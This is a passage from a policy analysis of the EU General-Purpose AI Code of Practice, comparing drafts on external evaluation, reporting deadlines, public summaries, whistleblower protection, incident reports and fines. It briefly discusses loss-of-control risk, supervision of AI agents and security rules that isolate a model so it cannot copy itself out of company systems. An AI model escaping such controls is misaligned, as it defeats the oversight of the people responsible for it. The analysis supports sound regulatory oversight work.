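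The Code's wording covers more internal use than this suggests. Signatories must assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. They may proceed with developing or using the model only if they have found the risks acceptable, and the glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. A company that finishes training a model in January, uses it for research and releases it in June must therefore assess and mitigate its risks during those five months too.

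The Code is weaker on timing. It requires lighter tests during development, but the company can leave the full assessment until just before release. The AI Office might not receive an account of the January research until June, when the company has to describe how it has used the model, including to develop other models. The Office should at least know earlier that the model exists, because providers must notify it when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

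Papadatos's objection is stronger if the company never releases the model, because the Code's deadlines for the full assessment and the report depend on a release. In its framework, a signatory must still take account of the models it is developing and using. In its reports on released models, it must also state how it intends to develop them further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The AI Office could learn something about an unreleased model from this, but it would not necessarily receive an assessment of that model's risks. The Code also can't extend the Act's scope, so if Papadatos is right about the Act, these requirements do not create a duty to assess such a model.

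### Discretion since the Code took effect

Gardhouse and colleagues returned to how much discretion companies have in their 2026 study of how the Act applies to AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. They argue that words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" leave providers to choose and justify their own measures. The rules can then adapt to new technology, but companies may interpret them differently, which makes enforcement harder. Two of the three authors work at The Future Society, so the article develops that organisation's criticism more than it independently confirms it.

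Their clearest example is loss of control. Every signatory must assess this risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues found little concrete guidance on how to reduce it. The Code does not discuss emergency stops or specific methods for supervising agents. It mentions ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identifying each agent and monitoring incidents, but does not require companies to adopt them.

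The article gives less weight to the Code's security rules, which include isolating a model so that it can't copy itself out of the company's systems. Companies have less freedom over these rules than over the safety mitigations, which are listed as examples. A signatory can skip any of those examples if its overall approach is appropriate, but if it departs from a listed security measure, it must achieve the same objective another way and explain how in its report to the AI Office.

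The Commission can reduce the uncertainty through further guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October 2026, is a report on Commitment 8, which concerns responsibility for systemic risk within a company. It focuses on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. That measure requires companies to assign four responsibilities:

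- overseeing how the company manages systemic risk
- managing the risks themselves
- supporting and monitoring that work
- giving the board assurance that it is adequate

Campos had called these rules the biggest change from existing practice, since few companies had anything similar. The Code lets companies assign the responsibilities to suit their own structure, but it also describes an arrangement that counts as compliance. Under that arrangement, for example, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development.

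The October report interprets the measure through its wording, context and purpose, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It also provides a detailed checklist for companies, which should make it easier to tell whether a company has put the right people in charge of systemic risk. The report does not cover Commitment 4, which deals with the level of risk those people may accept.

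## Who checks the companies

Companies decide how much risk is acceptable, so the Code's value depends heavily on whether anyone else can examine their reasoning. The drafters changed the main checks between versions, making some stricter and others weaker.

| Check | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only for risks that may be new, or that the company lacks the expertise to assess | For every identified systemic risk, with exemptions | Same default, but only for tests of the model |
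| Report to the AI Office | Before release | By release; two weeks earlier encouraged | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Publication | Framework and reports, with redactions | Framework and reports or similar documents, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess and mitigate risk | Summaries, only where necessary to assess or mitigate risk |
| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | The same, with the main duties under EU law listed | A commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture |
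| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Without undue delay | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 2 to 15 days |

### External evaluation

Reviewers of the third draft disagreed about whether it had strengthened or weakened external evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the social effects of data and AI, thought the drafters had considerably diluted the Code's safeguards since the first draft, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from external assessment. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters warned that the draft "severely restricted" external audits. WITNESS objected that companies could avoid outside assessment by citing their internal expertise or a "similarly safe" model.

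The Ada Lovelace Institute was right about the change from the second draft. Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company needed outside assessors for a risk only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The third draft, published by the European Commission, made external assessment the default for every systemic risk the company had identified. The company could still avoid this by pointing to a similar model, but it had to know that model's design and safeguards well, which ruled out most comparisons with a competitor's closed model.

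WITNESS was right about the exemption for similar models but wrong about expertise. The third draft did not exempt companies for having in-house experts, and even the second draft did not do so if a company's model might pose new risks.

Küsters's criticism applies better to audits of a company's procedures than to tests of its models. The second draft encouraged companies to have outsiders review their frameworks and model reports, and suggested using a positive result from an external auditor as a performance indicator. Neither idea appears in the third draft's rules on external assessment.

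The main argument for external evaluation is that companies have a conflict of interest in testing their own models. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, compared internal testing to writing and grading your own exam. Evaluators have wide discretion over how to test a model, which gives them room to bias the result. EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers, and yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Soder and Oueslati also argued that small firms building on a model need independent information about it because they can't force a large developer to provide information.

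They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that companies can't be left to check themselves. But Enron and Wirecard both had external auditors who failed to stop the fraud, so those two cases support strict rules on independence more than they support outside assessment itself.

According to the chairs' notes on the second draft, providers objected that there were too few qualified evaluators, that outside assessments could be unnecessary and onerous, and that a strict requirement might turn into approval before release. Some respondents wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. The AI Act gives that position some support, since Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not mention outside evaluators.

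The final text, published by the European Commission, keeps external evaluation as the default, alongside the company's own tests, with two exemptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The other is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. That company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Soder and Oueslati had proposed a search of the same length, four weeks, but wanted a failed search to be the only exemption.

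The third draft required outside evaluators to assess the systemic risks, which included testing the model, but the final text only requires them to carry out the tests. The company decides what the results mean for the risk. It also chooses the evaluators, although they must not be financially dependent on it or under its control.

### How the exemption for similar models works

A company may apply the exemption to one risk at a time, and only if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on both general benchmarks and those specific to the risk, although the company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

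Suppose a company has put model A through the full assessment and sent its report to the AI Office. It then plans three more releases:

- Model B is a smaller, cheaper version of A with lower scores throughout and the same safeguards. It needs no external evaluation.
- Model C matches A on general benchmarks but is much better at finding flaws in software. External evaluators must test it for cyber offence. The company can still rely on A for biological weapons if it finds no relevant difference there.
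- Model D is a new flagship with much higher general scores. It fails the comparison for every risk, so external evaluators must test it for all of them.

The exemption is therefore of little use for a major new release. Its limits are less effective against gradual change, because a model that has completed the process can apparently serve as the reference for the next one. Several minor gains could then add up without an external test. If reference model A later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference for model B or complete the checks it skipped.

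External testing continues after release, unless the model qualifies for the same exemption. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

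### Model reports and the release date

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain complained in July 2025 that companies did not have to publish model reports until after deployment, Transformer reported. Pour Demain said this meant "highly capable and risky models could be released in the EU" without the necessary checks.

The Code has separate rules for publishing a report and for sending it to the AI Office. The Office must receive the full report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) later. A company that takes this extra time must send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape.

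A company can meet the deadline by sending its report to the AI Office on the day of release, which leaves the Office no time to read it beforehand. The company does not have to wait for a reply. The first draft would have required companies to send reports before release. The chairs moved the deadline in the second draft because providers feared that reporting before release would suggest they needed approval.

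Pour Demain was therefore right that a model can reach the public before any authority has examined the company's case for releasing it. But before release, the company must still complete its own assessment and any external evaluation the Code requires.

The AI Office does get some information before a model is released. A company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before release and share it with the Office within five business days. The third draft would have required a company to send the Office an assessment of the model's expected capabilities, risks and planned safeguards within four weeks of notifying it about the model. The company would also have had to send updates if significant risks arose during development. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the draft's rules on sharing information before deployment but wanted them to be more robust. The final text requires no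 equivalent assessment, which is the best evidence for Pour Demain's complaint.

The final text is stricter than the third draft about checks after release. Küsters had criticised that draft for replacing regular reassessments with ad hoc ones, since risks can emerge unexpectedly. Companies must now update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update in some cases, such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

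### Public summaries

Farrell also called the Code's public transparency rules "underwhelming", because companies only had to publish summaries of their redacted safety policies. Under the Code, a company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective, and it does not have to publish a summary of a report on a "similarly safe or safer" model.

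The summary of a model report needs to give only a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the company's safeguards. In the third draft, the summary also covered the methods used and the reasons for releasing the model. The AI Office receives far more than the public does, including a detailed justification for the release, all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from external evaluators.

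Outside researchers may therefore learn that a company considers a risk acceptable without learning enough to challenge its reasoning. This also limits the benefit that Soder and Oueslati expected for small firms. External evaluators can publish their own findings, but the company doesn't have to include those findings in its summary.

The chairs weakened this rule after providers said that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. Article 55 does not mention publication, so the drafters could justify requiring it only as a way to reduce risk. But they acknowledged in their notes on the third draft that companies already commonly published such documents, so the Code may require less on this point than companies were doing voluntarily.

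### Whistleblowers

The Ada Lovelace Institute said that the third draft had "seemingly stripped back" whistleblower protection, and Küsters called the change a dismantling. But Campos said in his talk that the protection had disappeared in the last draft.

The third draft was much shorter on whistleblowing than the second. It dropped a list of companies' main duties under the EU's whistleblower directive, such as setting up confidential reporting channels, acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Companies still had these duties, because the directive applies whatever the Code says. The third draft kept a separate commitment not to retaliate against any worker who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. That commitment covered companies with fewer than 50 employees, which the second draft had only encouraged to offer protection.

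The bigger loss came in the final text, as Campos said. The separate commitment disappeared, and companies now promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". The text gives seven examples of what such a culture might look like, including not retaliating against whistleblowers and telling workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy. A company could leave out either of these and still argue that it had met the measure.

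The directive still protects many workers, but the chairs considered existing protection too limited. When the Code came out, they urged the AI Office to open a dedicated channel that would allow anonymous reports. The AI Office launched an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool makes it easier to report a problem, but it doesn't replace the promise not to retaliate that companies would have made under the third draft.

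### Incident reports

Incident reporting became stricter during the drafting. The second draft had no fixed deadlines and let companies concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, which left out violations of fundamental rights. The final text includes these violations and sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
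- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights

The same deadlines apply if the company has good reason to suspect that its model was involved. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A near miss does not require a report of its own.

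### Pressure on the drafters

The notes to the second and third drafts show that providers' objections led the chairs to move the deadline for model reports and relax the rules on publication. But the third draft still made external assessment the default, even though providers doubted there would be enough evaluators. The only concession was a grace period until November 2025.

Influence on the final text is harder to trace because the text came without notes explaining the changes. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether the US companies that Nemitz and Oueslati complained about asked for any particular deletion.

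A coalition of EU lawmakers criticised "the last-minute removal of key areas" and weaker rules on assessing and mitigating risk, Transformer reported. A comparison with the third draft partly supports their criticism. Between March and July, the drafters removed the early assessment of each model and the commitment on whistleblowers, and reduced the role of external evaluators. But they also added the six-monthly updates and a duty to consider risks to fundamental rights.

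Industry groups thought the Code still went too far. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that some had called the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, said the final text still placed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers". The French developer Mistral disagreed and called the rules manageable. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing, monitoring and transparency would cost only a small fraction of what companies spend on computing power to train the models covered. This answers the objection about cost better than the objection that the Code goes beyond what the Act demands, since even a cheap requirement can do that.

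### Fines and the AI Office's capacity

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of new models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, it must show that the company breached the AI Act itself, and not just a commitment in the Code, for instance by failing to assess a systemic risk or refusing to hand over documents.

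How well the fines deter depends on the company. One with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €3 billion. A young developer with a turnover below €500 million would risk at most €15 million, even if it had spent billions on training. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost such a developer far more than the fine.

These powers are of little use if the AI Office can't recognise a breach. In July 2025 the chairs called for many more staff and backed a proposal by a group of AI experts for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They praised the Office's staff but said constant urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a separate unit for that work, higher pay and faster hiring. Their model was the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited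 experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The workload could also grow quickly. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited an estimate that the rules on systemic risk would cover about 25 models, a number the chairs expected to rise steeply. The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, so the AI Office doesn't have to do all the technical work itself.
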